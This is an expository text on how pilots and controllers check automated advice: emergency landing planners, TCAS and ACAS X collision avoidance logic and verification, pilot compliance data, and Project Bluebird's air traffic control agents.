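| Airport | Runway | Weather | Distance | Score with weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | Score with weights 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.74 |

With the first set of weights, A's score is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.78, and the aid recommends A. With the second set, which doubles the weight on weather, it recommends B. A pilot can trace both sums but cannot determine from the arithmetic which weights to use.

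It can make the choice easier, though. Halfway between the two sets, with weights of 0.3, 0.45 and 0.25, both airports score 0.72. The pilot therefore only has to decide whether the weather should count for more or less than about 45% of this decision. That is still a judgement, and a pilot who sees only the two final scores can't tell that the recommendation depends on it.

Adding up ratings can also hide a fatal weakness. Suppose airport C has perfect ratings for runway and distance but 0 for weather, because nobody can land there in the fog. With the first set of weights, it scores 0.70, as much as B. The Emergency Landing Planner's approach formula avoids this by multiplying. If the cloud base is below the minimum, *C* = 0, and no other advantage of the approach can make up for it. A designer who uses a weighted sum has to remove such airports before ranking the rest.

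Some of the numbers in a score are factual estimates that researchers can test, such as how much a crosswind reduces the chance of a safe landing. Meuleau and colleagues wrote that, if they could start again, they would first have pilots fly approaches to many airports with different kinds of aircraft damage, and use the results to improve the risk model. Others express priorities, such as how many extra minutes of flying are worth accepting to land nearer a hospital. That depends on the patient, so simulated landings cannot settle it in advance.

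### What pilots checked

Pilots often did not know why the early planner preferred an airport. In *Evaluation of a recommender system for single pilot operations*, Dao, Koltai and colleagues (2015) questioned 35 pilots who had used the planner at a simulated ground station. The pilots said they understood the top recommendation in 73% of trials, which the researchers suspected was largely because of the pilots' own experience. One pilot wrote, "No clue why the recommendations were picked." In a simpler simulation with 12 pilots, Ho and colleagues found that the amount of explanation affected how much pilots trusted the planner.

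Sadler, Battiste and colleagues (2016), in *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, went on to record what pilots did. Twelve airline pilots, all but one with more than 10,000 flying hours, acted as ground operators. In each of six scenarios they had to find diversions for six aircraft under time pressure, which made 432 decisions in all. The display had three levels of explanation:

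- Baseline: the recommended airport and runway, the runway's length, the type of approach and the distance.
- Value: the same information and the probability of landing at the first attempt, such as 55%.
- Logic: all of this and a few sentences on the conditions en route, on the approach and at the runway that led to the estimate.

At every level, pilots could also call up the data behind the recommendation. The best available option had a success probability of 80% to 100% for half of the aircraft and 40% to 65% for the other half. The researchers counted how often pilots checked the airport's weather broadcast or approach chart, and how often they looked at other airports.

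| What pilots did | Baseline | Value and Logic |
|---|---|---|
| Checked the source data, low risk | about 62% | 28–34% |
| Checked the source data, high risk | 65% | 41–44% |
| Looked at other airports, low risk | 74% | 37–38% |
| Looked at other airports, high risk | 73% | 76–78% |

Pilots checked the source data much less often once they saw a success probability, and adding the reasons made little further difference. Trust was highest with the full explanation and lowest with none. Lyons, Sadler and colleagues reported the same trust result in *Shaping Trust Through Transparent Design*, but gave the number of pilots as 13.

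Pilots kept looking for alternatives when the risk was high, even though they checked the data less. Sadler and colleagues suggest that the pilots believed the risk estimate but not that the planner had found the best airport, though they don't explain why. One possible reason is that pilots can accept a 95% chance of a successful landing without comparing airports, but should accept a 55% chance only if the other airports are no better.

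The percentage itself may have deserved more checking. The designers of the original planner had considered their estimates too rough to show to pilots, and Sadler and colleagues do not report testing whether landings rated at 55% succeeded about 55% of the time. A precise-looking percentage can make checking seem unnecessary while giving the pilot no way to check it.

The abstract states that pilots checked recommendations more often when the risk was high (49% against 43%) and agreed with the planner more as transparency increased, but neither effect was statistically significant. Pilots accepted between 73% and 95% of the recommendations, depending on the condition. Risk did have a significant effect on agreement, but agreement rose with risk according to the results section and fell according to the discussion. The figures in the discussion support a fall. For high-risk aircraft, six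 of the 12 pilots accepted every recommendation when they saw only the probability, and two did when they also saw the reasons. With so few pilots, this difference could be due to chance, but it gives little support to the idea that more explanation always brings more agreement.

A more basic limit is that the planner always recommended the option it scored highest. The researchers never inserted a deliberately wrong recommendation, so they could not measure how often pilots would correctly reject one. Checking half as often did no harm in this experiment, but the same habit might have led pilots to miss an outdated weather report if the planner had used one. The results are good evidence that a displayed probability changes how pilots spend their time, but they cannot show whether explanations help pilots catch errors.

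In interviews afterwards, many pilots asked for the weather and the approach chart to appear automatically beside the recommendation, which would let them check the source data more quickly. One pilot's suggestion for improving how the planner decides was in effect the method it already used. Two expert pilots who had tried the scenarios beforehand wanted to change the weights themselves.

### Letting operators change the weights

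NASA's later ground stations allowed this. Battiste, Lachter and colleagues (2018), in *Human-Automation Teaming*, report that a participant in an earlier trial was unsure whether the tool was putting weather, distance or time first, and so relied more on their own judgement. In the version Brandt and colleagues tested, the operator chose one of 13 types of event, and the planner loaded a set of weights for it. The screen showed the weights as sliders above a table of airports, which gave the factors in familiar units such as nautical miles instead of scores. For a medical emergency, the preset weights favoured arrival time and the distance to a hospital. In one example, the planner put Cheyenne first because it had a trauma centre three nautical miles from the airport. Denver was closer to the aircraft, but its trauma centre was further from the runway. An operator who thought reaching the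 ground quickly mattered more could move the sliders and run the ranking again.

Four dispatchers and two pilots worked with this station and with a plainer one. On a nine-point scale, they rated their confidence in the diversions they chose at 7.8 with the new station and 6.3 with the plainer one, and they rated the usefulness of the weights at 8.3. But the new station also had an electronic checklist and the table of factors, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the sliders. Higher confidence also does not show that the diversions were better.

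Strybel, Keeler and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring the Effectiveness of Human Autonomy Teaming*, analysed what the same six people did. When a fire broke out in a lavatory, five of the six changed the weight on distance, which suggests that the preset weights suited few of them. Only one changed any weights in the medical emergency. The participants took 101 seconds on average over each change of flight plan, compared with 64 seconds at the plainer station, and spent about twice as long looking at the planner's display. They spent less time looking at the other displays, though that difference was not quite significant. The researchers had treated time on those displays as a sign of checking. They asked whether the extra time per change led to better decisions but had no data on this.

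The sliders can help operators examine a disagreement. NASA HAT Lab's *Contingency Management with Human Autonomy Teaming* (2018) quotes a participant who liked seeing how the computer's decision differed from their own. In the invented example, a pilot who prefers B could find that B ranks first only if weather counts for more than about 45%, and then consider whether it should. But the same pilot could raise the weight until B came first and take the new ranking as support for B, when it only reflected the pilot's own preference.

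Adjustable weights make most sense for priorities, which the operator may understand better than the designer. They are riskier for matters of fact. If the crews in the earlier simulator study had been able to raise the weight on runway length, they could have moved Colorado Springs to the top of the list. NASA's sliders did not allow exactly that, because risk was a single factor alongside fuel, arrival time, distance, services and medical care, but an operator could still reduce the weight on risk as a whole. Sliders also cannot add a factor that the designers left out, such as the traffic heading for Hanover in the study by Zhang and colleagues.

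NASA then put the tools on a tablet in the cockpit, and 12 airline pilots flew with and without them. Battiste and colleagues report that the pilots preferred having the tools, but their ratings of workload, trust and situation awareness did not differ between the two conditions. This seems inconsistent with the paper's abstract, which states that pilots reported a lower workload.

### Recent diversion aids

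Designers still make these choices in current aids. The German Aerospace Centre has built a prototype for the Airbus A320 that ranks airports on the spare runway length after stopping, the fuel on arrival, the distance, the crosswind and the forecast of thunderclouds. Paul, González Cabeza and Schmitz (2025), in *Evaluation of an Alternate Airport Assistant Prototype*, gave all five criteria equal weight. Equal weighting is also a judgement, though it can look neutral. It assumes that once the aid has put the criteria on a common scale, a given difference on one matters as much as the same difference on any other.

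The prototype uses a method called TOPSIS, which defines an ideal airport with the best value on every criterion and a worst airport with the worst value on every criterion. It ranks the real airports by how close they are to the ideal and how far they are from the worst. In the usual form of the method, the ideal and worst values depend on which airports are on the list, so removing one airport can change the order of the others. To trace why one airport ranks above another, a pilot therefore needs the figures for the whole list, whereas with a weighted sum the figures for those two airports are enough.

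Other parts of the display are much easier to check. The prototype colours unsuitable runways red and shows the cause when the pilot points at one. In one test scenario, a jammed rudder limited the crosswind for landing to 15 knots, a limit that a pilot can quickly compare with a forecast. Fourteen pilots went through two scenarios in a video call, without operating the prototype, and rated most of its features favourably. Four found the bars that compared airports hard to interpret because the prototype scaled them to the largest value on the list. Thirteen said that its filters did not cover their airlines' needs. Pilots proposed additions such as maintenance, medical care and a second runway in case the first closed. The study did not measure whether the prototype led to better choices.

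The meaning of "risk" differs between aids. The Emergency Landing Planner counted expected deaths, while *Airspace-aware Contingency Landing Planning* (2026) measures the time an emergency route spends in or near busy traffic corridors and no-fly zones. The newer method may rank a longer route that avoids other aircraft above a shorter one that the older formula would rank higher. Both rankings could be free of errors, but a pilot who saw only a number labelled "risk" beside each airport would not know which harm it measured.

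## Collision avoidance advice taken from a table of costs

An airliner's collision avoidance system also picks an action by comparing calculated numbers, but the pilot never sees them and has about five seconds to start following its advice. The system is the last defence against a mid-air collision, after airspace design and air traffic control, and acts mainly in the final minute before two aircraft would meet. It first alerts the pilot to nearby traffic. If a collision looks likely, it issues a resolution advisory (RA), which tells the pilot to climb, descend or limit the aircraft's vertical speed.

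Since the 1990s, airliners have carried the rule-based Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). Its successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), looks up the cost of each possible advisory in a table that engineers computed in advance. In *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), some of whom helped develop ACAS X, explain how both systems work.

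### How TCAS chooses

TCAS first extends the current paths of both aircraft in straight lines. If the time to their closest approach and the predicted distance between them both fall below set limits, it issues an alert or an RA. To choose the RA, it projects a standard climb and a standard descent. In each projection, the pilot takes five seconds to react, and the aircraft then accelerates vertically at a constant rate. TCAS chooses the direction that leaves more height between the aircraft, then projects the advisories available in that direction and picks the weakest one that leaves enough height.

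In an example from Katz and colleagues, descending leaves more room than climbing, and the aircraft need to pass at least 400 feet apart vertically. TCAS tries four advisories: limit the climb to 500 feet per minute, stop climbing, descend at 1,500 feet per minute, and descend at 2,500 feet per minute. The first two leave less than 400 feet, so the pilot receives the third, to descend at 1,500 feet per minute.

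A pilot with a diagram and a few minutes could trace this simplified version. The real system has many more rules, including rules for when to strengthen or reverse an RA and when to stay silent because the other aircraft's position is too uncertain. In *ACAS X* (Rosenkrans, 2014), Michael Castle, an engineer working for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), says that only a small group of people really understand the code. He also says that more than 80% of TCAS alerts occur when the aircraft are safely separated. Engineers found these alerts hard to remove because changing one rule could affect collision risk in ways that were difficult to predict.

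### How engineers fill the ACAS X table

The designers of ACAS X describe an encounter as a Markov decision process, a model in which each action leads to various next situations with given probabilities. For the version that gives vertical advice, the model has four parts:

- States: the difference in height between the aircraft, the vertical speed of each, the previous advisory, and the time until they are too close horizontally.
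- Actions: the possible RAs, and no RA.
- Transition model: the probability of each next state after each action. The other aircraft, called the intruder, accelerates up or down at random, and the pilot's delay in responding also varies.
- Penalties: a large one for a collision, and smaller ones for issuing, strengthening or reversing an RA.

The penalties determine how many unnecessary alerts are worth accepting to prevent a collision. Castle gives illustrative weights of 1 for a near collision and 0.01 for an alert. With these weights, an RA is worth issuing if it lowers the risk of a near collision by more than about one percentage point. The choice of weights sets a priority, as does the choice of how much weight to give distance in a diversion aid. The designers spent 15 months adjusting the system and had to find a balance acceptable to regulators, manufacturers and pilots' associations.

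A computer then fills the table by dynamic programming, which means working backwards from the end of the encounter. When the time to horizontal conflict reaches zero, the cost is large if the aircraft are at about the same height and zero if they are not. One step earlier, the cost of taking action *a* in state *s* is

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *c*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × min *Q*(*s*′, *a*′).

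Here *c* is the immediate penalty and *P* is the probability that state *s*′ follows. The minimum is the cost of the best action *a*′ in that next state, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The computer repeats this calculation for earlier and earlier times, so each entry accounts for every later opportunity to act.

### Why the best advice may be to wait

Working backwards can produce advice that looks wrong. Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same height, and in five seconds the intruder will have drifted above or below, with equal probability. In this invented example, a collision has a cost of 1 and an RA has a cost of 0.01.

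Once the intruder is above, a descent has a cost of 0.01 for the RA and leaves a 0.5% risk of collision, which brings the total to 0.015. Once the intruder is below, a climb has the same total cost. Waiting leads to one of these two states, so its cost is also 0.015. An immediate climb has a cost of 0.01 for the RA and carries no risk if the intruder drifts below, but a 4% risk if it drifts above, so its total cost is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.03. The cost of an immediate descent is also 0.03, so the best choice is to wait, even though the danger is already obvious.

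Katz and colleagues show this pattern in a simplified version of ACAS X with only three actions. When both aircraft are level and at nearly the same height, the system waits until it is clearer which will be higher. It also issues no RA when a collision is so close that neither a climb nor a descent can prevent it, because an RA would only add a penalty. A pilot who sees an aircraft approaching at the same height and hears no instruction can't tell whether the system is waiting, is silent because no maneuver would help, or has failed.

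### Looking up the advice in flight

An aircraft's sensors do not measure the state exactly, so ACAS X works with a belief state, which is a set of possible states and their probabilities. For each action, it looks up the cost in each possible state and averages these costs, weighted by probability.

The costs in this example are invented:

| Action | Cost if the intruder is slightly below (probability 0.7) | Cost if it is slightly above (probability 0.3) | Average cost |
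|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 10 | 40 | 19 |
| Descend | 30 | 5 | 22.5 |

The average cost of a climb is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 40 = 19, so ACAS X advises a climb. If the probabilities were 0.6 and 0.4, a climb would cost 22 and a descent 20, and the system would advise a descent. The advice changes when the first probability is about 64%, so a small change in a sensor reading can reverse it without any change that a pilot would notice. Once the system has advised a climb, however, that advisory becomes part of the state, and the penalty for reversing it makes a switch less likely.

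ACAS X then adds what its designers call online costs for factors the table leaves out. Near the ground, for example, it raises the cost of descending. If it added 5 to the descent in the second case, the descent would cost 25 and the climb would again have the lower cost. Online costs also coordinate two equipped aircraft. The one with the lower transponder address chooses first and sends the other a message such as "do not climb". The second aircraft then adds a very large cost to every action that would violate this instruction. ACAS X repeats the whole calculation every second.

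Anyone can follow the sum in the example, but the table entries are hard to check. A figure such as 10 summarizes a vast number of possible futures, and tracing it would mean repeating the backward calculation. When TCAS advises a descent, the reason can be given in terms a pilot would use, such as that descending at 1,500 feet per minute leaves 400 feet between the aircraft, whereas the only reason available for the same advice from ACAS X is that descending has the lowest cost.

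The pilot's display shows none of this. Rosenkrans reports that the designers deliberately made ACAS X look like TCAS, with the same RAs on the same displays, so that pilots could respond with the same general training. Showing the costs would probably not help, because they have no unit that a pilot could compare with anything outside the window, and they would change before the pilot had finished reading them. TCAS does not display its projections either, so pilots have not lost any information.

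### Pilots who trusted their own judgement

Pilots can still compare an instruction with what they would have done themselves. *Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands During Closely Spaced Parallel Approaches* (Pritchett and Hansman, 1997) examines what happens when the two differ. It cites an earlier survey, which found that pilots intentionally disregarded 24.7% of the manoeuvres that TCAS commanded.

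In their first experiment, 18 airline pilots flew a simulator towards one of two parallel runways 4,300 feet apart while another aircraft approached the other runway. In every run the other aircraft strayed towards them. The pilots had no view outside but could see the traffic on a display, and in two thirds of the runs a version of TCAS also displayed an escape manoeuvre for them to fly. They did not fly it as displayed in about 40% of these runs, and they avoided the other aircraft less successfully when they deviated from the manoeuvre. The pilots chose when to deviate, so some of that difference may reflect harder encounters.

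Parallel approaches are a good place to look for disagreement because intuition about them can be wrong. Two aircraft flying side by side at the same speed look dangerous. But if they are 2,000 feet apart and one suddenly turns 30 degrees towards the other, it moves about 3,460 feet forwards while crossing the gap. The other moves 4,000 feet in that time, so the turning aircraft passes behind it. To hit the other aircraft, it would have to start about 540 feet ahead.

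In the second experiment, participants had no alerting system and decided for themselves when and how to escape. Their decisions fitted simple strategies that work poorly against some collision paths. If a pilot checks a more sophisticated system's advice against such a strategy, the two will therefore sometimes conflict, and the advice may be right.

In the third experiment, Pritchett and Hansman drew the system's alerting criteria on the traffic display, so participants could see how close the other aircraft was to triggering an alert. Their reactions became more consistent, sometimes matched the sophisticated criteria better, and suggested that they believed the alerts more. These changes are useful if the criteria are sound, but they do not show that pilots would have recognised a wrong alert.

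### How often pilots comply

RAs are rare. Drozdowski and Michalski (2020), in *What's Going On Up There?*, counted one for every 6,567 flight hours over the busiest part of Europe, so a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would receive one about every eight years. About two thirds were instructions to level off. These typically occur when an aircraft climbs or descends quickly towards its assigned level while another flies 1,000 feet beyond it. Air traffic control has separated the two correctly, and the pilot already intends to level off, but TCAS predicts a conflict because it uses the current vertical speeds.

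The same two researchers work for EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic management across Europe, and they used a year of radar data to measure how pilots responded. FlightGlobal reported 1,184 advisories from the first edition of their study. After removing duplicates, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, counted 1,176 first RAs that lasted at least eight seconds. They also added a second way of judging the response, which changed the results considerably:

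| Response after eight seconds | Original method | Revised method |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak | 24%, including no response | 31% |
| No response | Not separate | 9% |
| Opposite direction | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 4% |

The original method used only the aircraft's vertical speed after eight seconds. The revised one also uses its vertical speed when the RA began, and allows the pilot five seconds to react before a normal acceleration. If an aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute when the pilot is told to level off, a pilot who responds exactly as the standards expect will still be climbing at about 1,550 feet per minute after eight seconds. The revised method counts this as following the RA, whereas the original could count it as flying the opposite way. Under the original method, 315 of the 348 "opposite" responses were to instructions to level off.

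Michalski and Drozdowski themselves suspect that the original method counted too many opposite responses, and suggest settling the question with data recorded on board. Until then, the claim that a third of pilots fly the opposite way is not established. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a notice from the international pilots' and controllers' associations (IFALPA and IFATCA), repeated the figure from the first edition.

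Compliance with RAs to climb or descend was poor under either method. Even by the revised method, pilots were following only 30% of climb RAs and 34% of descend RAs after eight seconds. Of 38 aircraft flying level when they received one of these RAs, two were following it after eight seconds and 24 had shown no measurable response. These numbers are small, and radar measures vertical speed with some delay, but compliance with these two types of RA was no better after 12 seconds.

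Pilots reported better compliance when surveyed. According to EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA Not Followed*, a survey of 3,800 pilots from 95 countries found that they did not follow 15% of RAs, and flew the opposite way in 6%. The main reason they gave, in 45% of the cases where they did not comply, was that they could see the other aircraft. This only partly fits the radar data, because compliance was also low at high altitude, where aircraft approach each other faster and pilots have less chance of seeing another aircraft in time. Michalski and Drozdowski mention a common belief that pilots instructed to level off delay their response until they reach their assigned level.

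The radar study did not examine pilots' reasons. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, a summary updated in March 2025, gives the same figures and calls for separate research into those reasons. All the data concern TCAS, so they cannot show whether pilots comply less with advice whose logic is harder to understand. Some of the pilots who kept climbing may have had the other aircraft in sight and been right to ignore the instruction, but the data do not identify which RAs were unnecessary or wrong, so the study cannot count correct rejections.

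Aircraft passed farther apart when pilots complied. In 18 close encounters where TCAS told the pilot to descend, the average vertical distance was 407 feet when the pilot followed the RA, 295 feet when the response was too weak and 60 feet when the pilot did the opposite. Only four pilots followed the RA and only two did the opposite, and the other aircraft's movements also affected the distances.

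### Why pilots have a duty to follow an RA

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were converging at the same height over Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Moments later, the Tupolev's TCAS issued an instruction to climb, and the Boeing's issued an instruction to descend. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. They collided, and all 71 people on board died.

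The controller's instruction might have worked if the Boeing had stayed level. But TCAS had chosen the two manoeuvres as a pair, and each was safe only if the other crew also followed its advice. A pilot cannot judge such advice by looking at only one aircraft. Simulations cited by Katz and colleagues give an idea of how much coordination helps: TCAS reduces the risk of collision by a factor of about eight if one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and both crews respond.

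Procedures therefore give an RA priority over a controller's instruction. Once a pilot reports an RA, the controller must stop giving that aircraft separation instructions. The airline association IATA tells crews to report immediately any RA that takes them away from their clearance, and to return to their assigned level when the system announces that the conflict is over. IFALPA and IFATCA add that a pilot who decides not to follow an RA should never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to it. They also warn pilots not to assume that the aircraft they can see is the one on the display, which weakens the most common reason for ignoring an RA.

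In 84% of the encounters in the radar study, only one aircraft received an RA, so coordination is only part of the case for compliance. In those encounters, the duty to comply rests on the view that TCAS usually has better information than a pilot with a few seconds to look. The accident also exposed a weakness in TCAS. Katz and colleagues note that its logic can perform badly when people behave differently from its assumptions. The design of ACAS X accounts for some of this behavior, since its transition model includes pilots who respond late and intruders that change their vertical speed.

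### How engineers check the advice beforehand

A pilot who must comply within seconds has to rely on checks that engineers made years earlier, mostly through simulation. For ACAS X, researchers used nine months of US radar tracks to build encounter models, which generate realistic pairs of flight paths. One part of each model draws the starting positions and speeds, and another draws the changes from moment to moment. Engineers run the collision avoidance system through these encounters and count near mid-air collisions, defined as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

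Near-collisions are very rare. If one occurred in every billion encounters, engineers using ordinary sampling would have to simulate billions of encounters to estimate the rate. They can instead simulate dangerous encounters more often than they occur and give each one less weight in the result. Another method, adaptive stress testing, uses machine learning to search for the most likely ways the system could fail. In tests that Castle described in 2014, near-collisions were 40–60% as likely with a prototype of ACAS X as with TCAS, and the prototype issued 30–40% fewer RAs. These figures are averages over simulated encounters, and they depend on how well the models represent real traffic.

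Proofs can cover every case that satisfies their assumptions. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues used proofs to check a development version of the table. For each advisory, they worked out where an intruder could be with no possibility of a near collision if the pilot complied. They proved these safe regions correct using a computer program that checks every step of a proof. They then compared the regions with the table's advice at about 648.6 billion combinations of positions, speeds and previous advisories.

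For a pilot who responds after three seconds, 97.7% of the combinations passed. That figure includes cases where no available advisory met the test, so it is not the share of advice that was safe. In the other 2.3%, about 15 billion combinations, the table's advice failed the test although a different advisory would have met it.

An RA can create a danger. In one failure, an aircraft was climbing at 3,000 feet per minute, and an intruder 4,000 feet ahead and 1,200 feet above was descending at the same rate. If both continued, they would reach the same height well before they met, and after 22 seconds they would pass about 1,000 feet apart vertically. But the RA from the table was "do not climb". A pilot who obeyed at once would level off 155 feet higher as the intruder came down to nearly the same height, and the two would pass 67 feet apart. Jeannin and colleagues traced the fault mainly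 to an inaccurate estimate of the time until the aircraft would meet, and the developers began improving that part of the system.

A pilot who wanted to continue the climb would have been right to reject this RA, but would have had no good way to know that at the time. The proofs revealed the fault before any passengers depended on the system.

Many of the other failures may not be real dangers. In the model, the pilot follows the first advisory indefinitely, whereas ACAS X would often correct it a few seconds later. The model also leaves out some dangers, because it assumes that the system has perfect sensors, that neither aircraft turns, and that the intruder keeps a constant vertical speed. The comparison did not cover the online costs or the values that ACAS X calculates between the points in the table. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland,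 Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) removes one of these simplifications by letting the intruder manoeuvre. It treats the encounter as a game and proves conditions under which the pilot can always avoid a collision, whatever the intruder does within set limits. Engineers would still have to check whether the table's advice satisfies these conditions.

Engineers also tested ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, in 279 scripted encounters between real aircraft and in nine months of ordinary flying across the United States. The flights revealed problems with its traffic alerts and its tracking of other aircraft. ACAS Xa now has a published technical standard, and an FAA order sets out how manufacturers can build it. However, Katz and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that regulators still required TCAS, and expected it to remain in use long after ACAS X arrived. Both systems automatically broadcast every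 RA, so researchers could repeat the European radar study as more aircraft carry ACAS X. Pilots see the same displays with either system, so the study could show whether they comply more often when fewer of the alerts are unnecessary.

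## Air traffic control agents that propose clearances

Air traffic controllers separate aircraft long before a collision avoidance system would issue an RA, so they often have minutes to judge advice. Each controller looks after one block of airspace, called a sector, and gives clearances to the aircraft in it. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) reports that controllers' current tools predict flight paths and warn of conflicts but do not suggest how to resolve them.

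Project Bluebird is a partnership between the UK air traffic control provider NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute. It is developing agents, which are programs that choose clearances. So far the agents have controlled simulated traffic by themselves, but the researchers are exploring how the agents could propose clearances to a controller, who would then have to judge them.

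### Keeping aircraft apart

In the simulated sector, two aircraft must stay at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. They are in conflict if their predicted paths would break both limits at once. The controller also has to get every aircraft to the level agreed with the next sector, without needless detours.

NATS instructors expect more than this minimum. They teach trainees to "ensure" separation, which means the aircraft will stay apart even if nobody gives another instruction. If an aircraft has to climb through the level of another that will cross its path, the controller could clear it to climb all the way, expecting it to be well above the other aircraft by the time their paths cross. This may work, but it depends on the wind, the rate of climb and how soon the pilot responds. The controller could instead clear it to a level 1,000 feet below the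 other aircraft, which is safe even if the radio fails, and then clear it higher once they have passed.

Ensured separation is also much easier to check because the controller only has to compare two levels, whereas the first clearance requires a forecast of two flight paths. It therefore works much like the certificates that Fok and Weld describe.

### Rules and joint optimisation

Hawk, the simpler of Project Bluebird's first two agents, is a decision tree. Its developers wrote the rules from training materials, instructors' comments and interviews with experts. One set of rules resolves conflicts, and another shortens routes and reduces the time aircraft spend below their cruising level. If two aircraft need to exchange levels, for example, Hawk can turn them onto headings that keep them apart while one climbs and the other descends. It does not plan beyond the next clearance.

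Falcon plans each aircraft's whole path through the sector as a series of points, each with a level. It uses an optimisation method called CMA-ES, which generates random variations of a plan, scores them, and generates the next batch closer to those that scored well. When an aircraft enters the sector, Falcon first looks for the most efficient plan for it and identifies the aircraft that this plan would affect. It then identifies any aircraft that those affect in turn, and optimises all their plans together.

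A controller could trace Hawk's choice by going down the tree. Tracing Falcon's would mean going through many batches of random variations, and no step would correspond to a thought such as "pass behind that one". The finished plans are visible, so a controller can still check whether they bring two aircraft too close together, but it is harder to see why a plan takes the form it does. For example, aircraft A may need B to move out of the way, and B may be able to move only if C descends first. A controller looking only at C would see no reason for its descent.

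Carvell and colleagues tested both agents with the final exercises of the NATS basic course, which trainee controllers also take. Instructors watched three half-hour runs by each agent, and an assessor graded it on four competencies. In January 2025, Hawk failed all four. Falcon passed only coordination, which covers the levels agreed with neighbouring sectors, because its designers had made those levels a constraint on every plan. Falcon's solutions looked less like the techniques the college teaches. The developers revised Hawk's rules, and in August it passed everything except safety.

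The comments on safety are more informative than the grades. Falcon never let two aircraft get too close, but in several situations it had not ensured that they would stay apart. Hawk also kept the aircraft apart throughout, but the assessor counted six failures to ensure separation and one unsafe clearance. An agent can evidently keep aircraft apart with clearances that a controller could not have confirmed at a glance.

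These grades depend on expert judgement, which varies. At least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 runs, some by agents and some by human trainees, and the average correlation between their scores was 0.59. The instructors were about as consistent in scoring the agents as in scoring the trainees.

### What controllers made of the two agents

In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) asked controllers to think aloud while they watched Hawk and Falcon manage a simulated sector. When a controller selected an aircraft, the screen highlighted the "relevant" aircraft, those the agent treated as limiting what the selected one could safely do. It also listed the agent's recent clearances and, for Falcon, showed the planned paths.

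The highlighting let controllers find a fault in Hawk's reasoning. Hawk had marked a slower aircraft as relevant because a faster one was catching up with it. The controllers pointed out that the difference in speed was only 12 knots, "which is basically nothing". At that rate, the gap closes by only one nautical mile every five minutes, so two aircraft 10 miles apart would take 25 minutes to reach the 5-mile limit. At a typical cruising speed of 450 knots, they would fly almost 190 nautical miles in that time.

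This checked one step in the agent's computation, which was possible because the step matched a question that controllers ask anyway. They could not explain everything Hawk did. In one case, Hawk kept an aircraft on an assigned heading when they thought a competent controller would have let the aircraft return to its own route. Hawk's list of past clearances may also mislead controllers. They can infer from it whether Hawk behaves as though it had a plan, but Hawk has none, so it may not do what the apparent plan would require next.

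The controllers saw an advantage in Falcon's complete plans but found its behaviour harder to interpret than Hawk's. One said that Hawk immediately showed what was relevant to an aircraft, whereas Falcon also showed its plans for all the other flights, which was "a lot to interpret". Each plan made sense only in combination with several others, and the controller had to work out how they were connected.

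Procter and colleagues call their findings preliminary. They do not report how many controllers took part, and they did not measure whether the displays helped anyone accept good clearances or reject bad ones. The study therefore provides better evidence of what questions controllers ask than of how well they can answer them.

### Following one conflict through Mallard

*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) presents Mallard, Project Bluebird's third agent, which combines rules that controllers would recognise with a simulation of what would happen next. Mallard is designed for future airspace where aircraft follow fixed GPS-guided routes. Each route has a lane 3.5 nautical miles to either side of its centreline, so Mallard chooses among a few lanes, levels and speeds rather than dozens of headings.

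Suppose two aircraft are flying towards each other along the same centreline at the same level and at similar speeds. Mallard would deal with them as follows:

1. It gives each aircraft the most efficient plan, as if there were no other traffic. Both plans keep to the centreline.
2. It simulates the next hour of traffic, including cases where the wind changes or pilots respond late. It also simulates 15 minutes in which all radio contact fails and no aircraft receives further instructions. The two aircraft come too close, and Mallard records a conflict.
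3. It classifies the conflict by vertical movement (four types), relative heading (three) and relative speed (three), which makes 36 possible classes. This one is level, head-on and at similar speeds.
4. It traces the conflict back to the part of each plan that causes it, the instruction to follow the centreline. The later instructions to descend can stay as they are.
5. It looks up the ranked strategies for this class. The first is for each aircraft to move to the lane on its own left, which puts them on opposite sides of the centreline and 7 nautical miles apart.
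6. It inserts this manoeuvre into both plans and simulates the whole sector again. If a third aircraft is now in the way, Mallard tries to resolve that conflict too, adding up to three changes in a row. If that fails, it goes back and tries the next strategy, in which one aircraft descends.
7. It accepts the first set of plans that keeps every aircraft safely separated. The clearances to change lanes are then ready to issue. Each aircraft returns to the centreline only when they have passed each other and are more than 5 miles apart.

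A controller can check the separation with a short sum. The lanes are 7 nautical miles apart and the navigation standard keeps each aircraft within 1 nautical mile of its lane, so the two will be at least 7 − 1 − 1 = 5 nautical miles apart. If the radio fails, they stay in their lanes. Their return to the centreline depends on their positions, not on the time, so the plan still makes sense if the wind slows one of them down.

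Other claims are harder to check. The controller cannot confirm by looking at the two lanes that the change will cause no trouble elsewhere in the next hour. Kent and colleagues have built a display, intended mainly for training and later review, that lets controllers move through the predicted traffic and see each conflict, its class and the chosen strategy. During live work, controllers would see only the proposed paths, the clearances and any conflict alerts, unless they asked for more.

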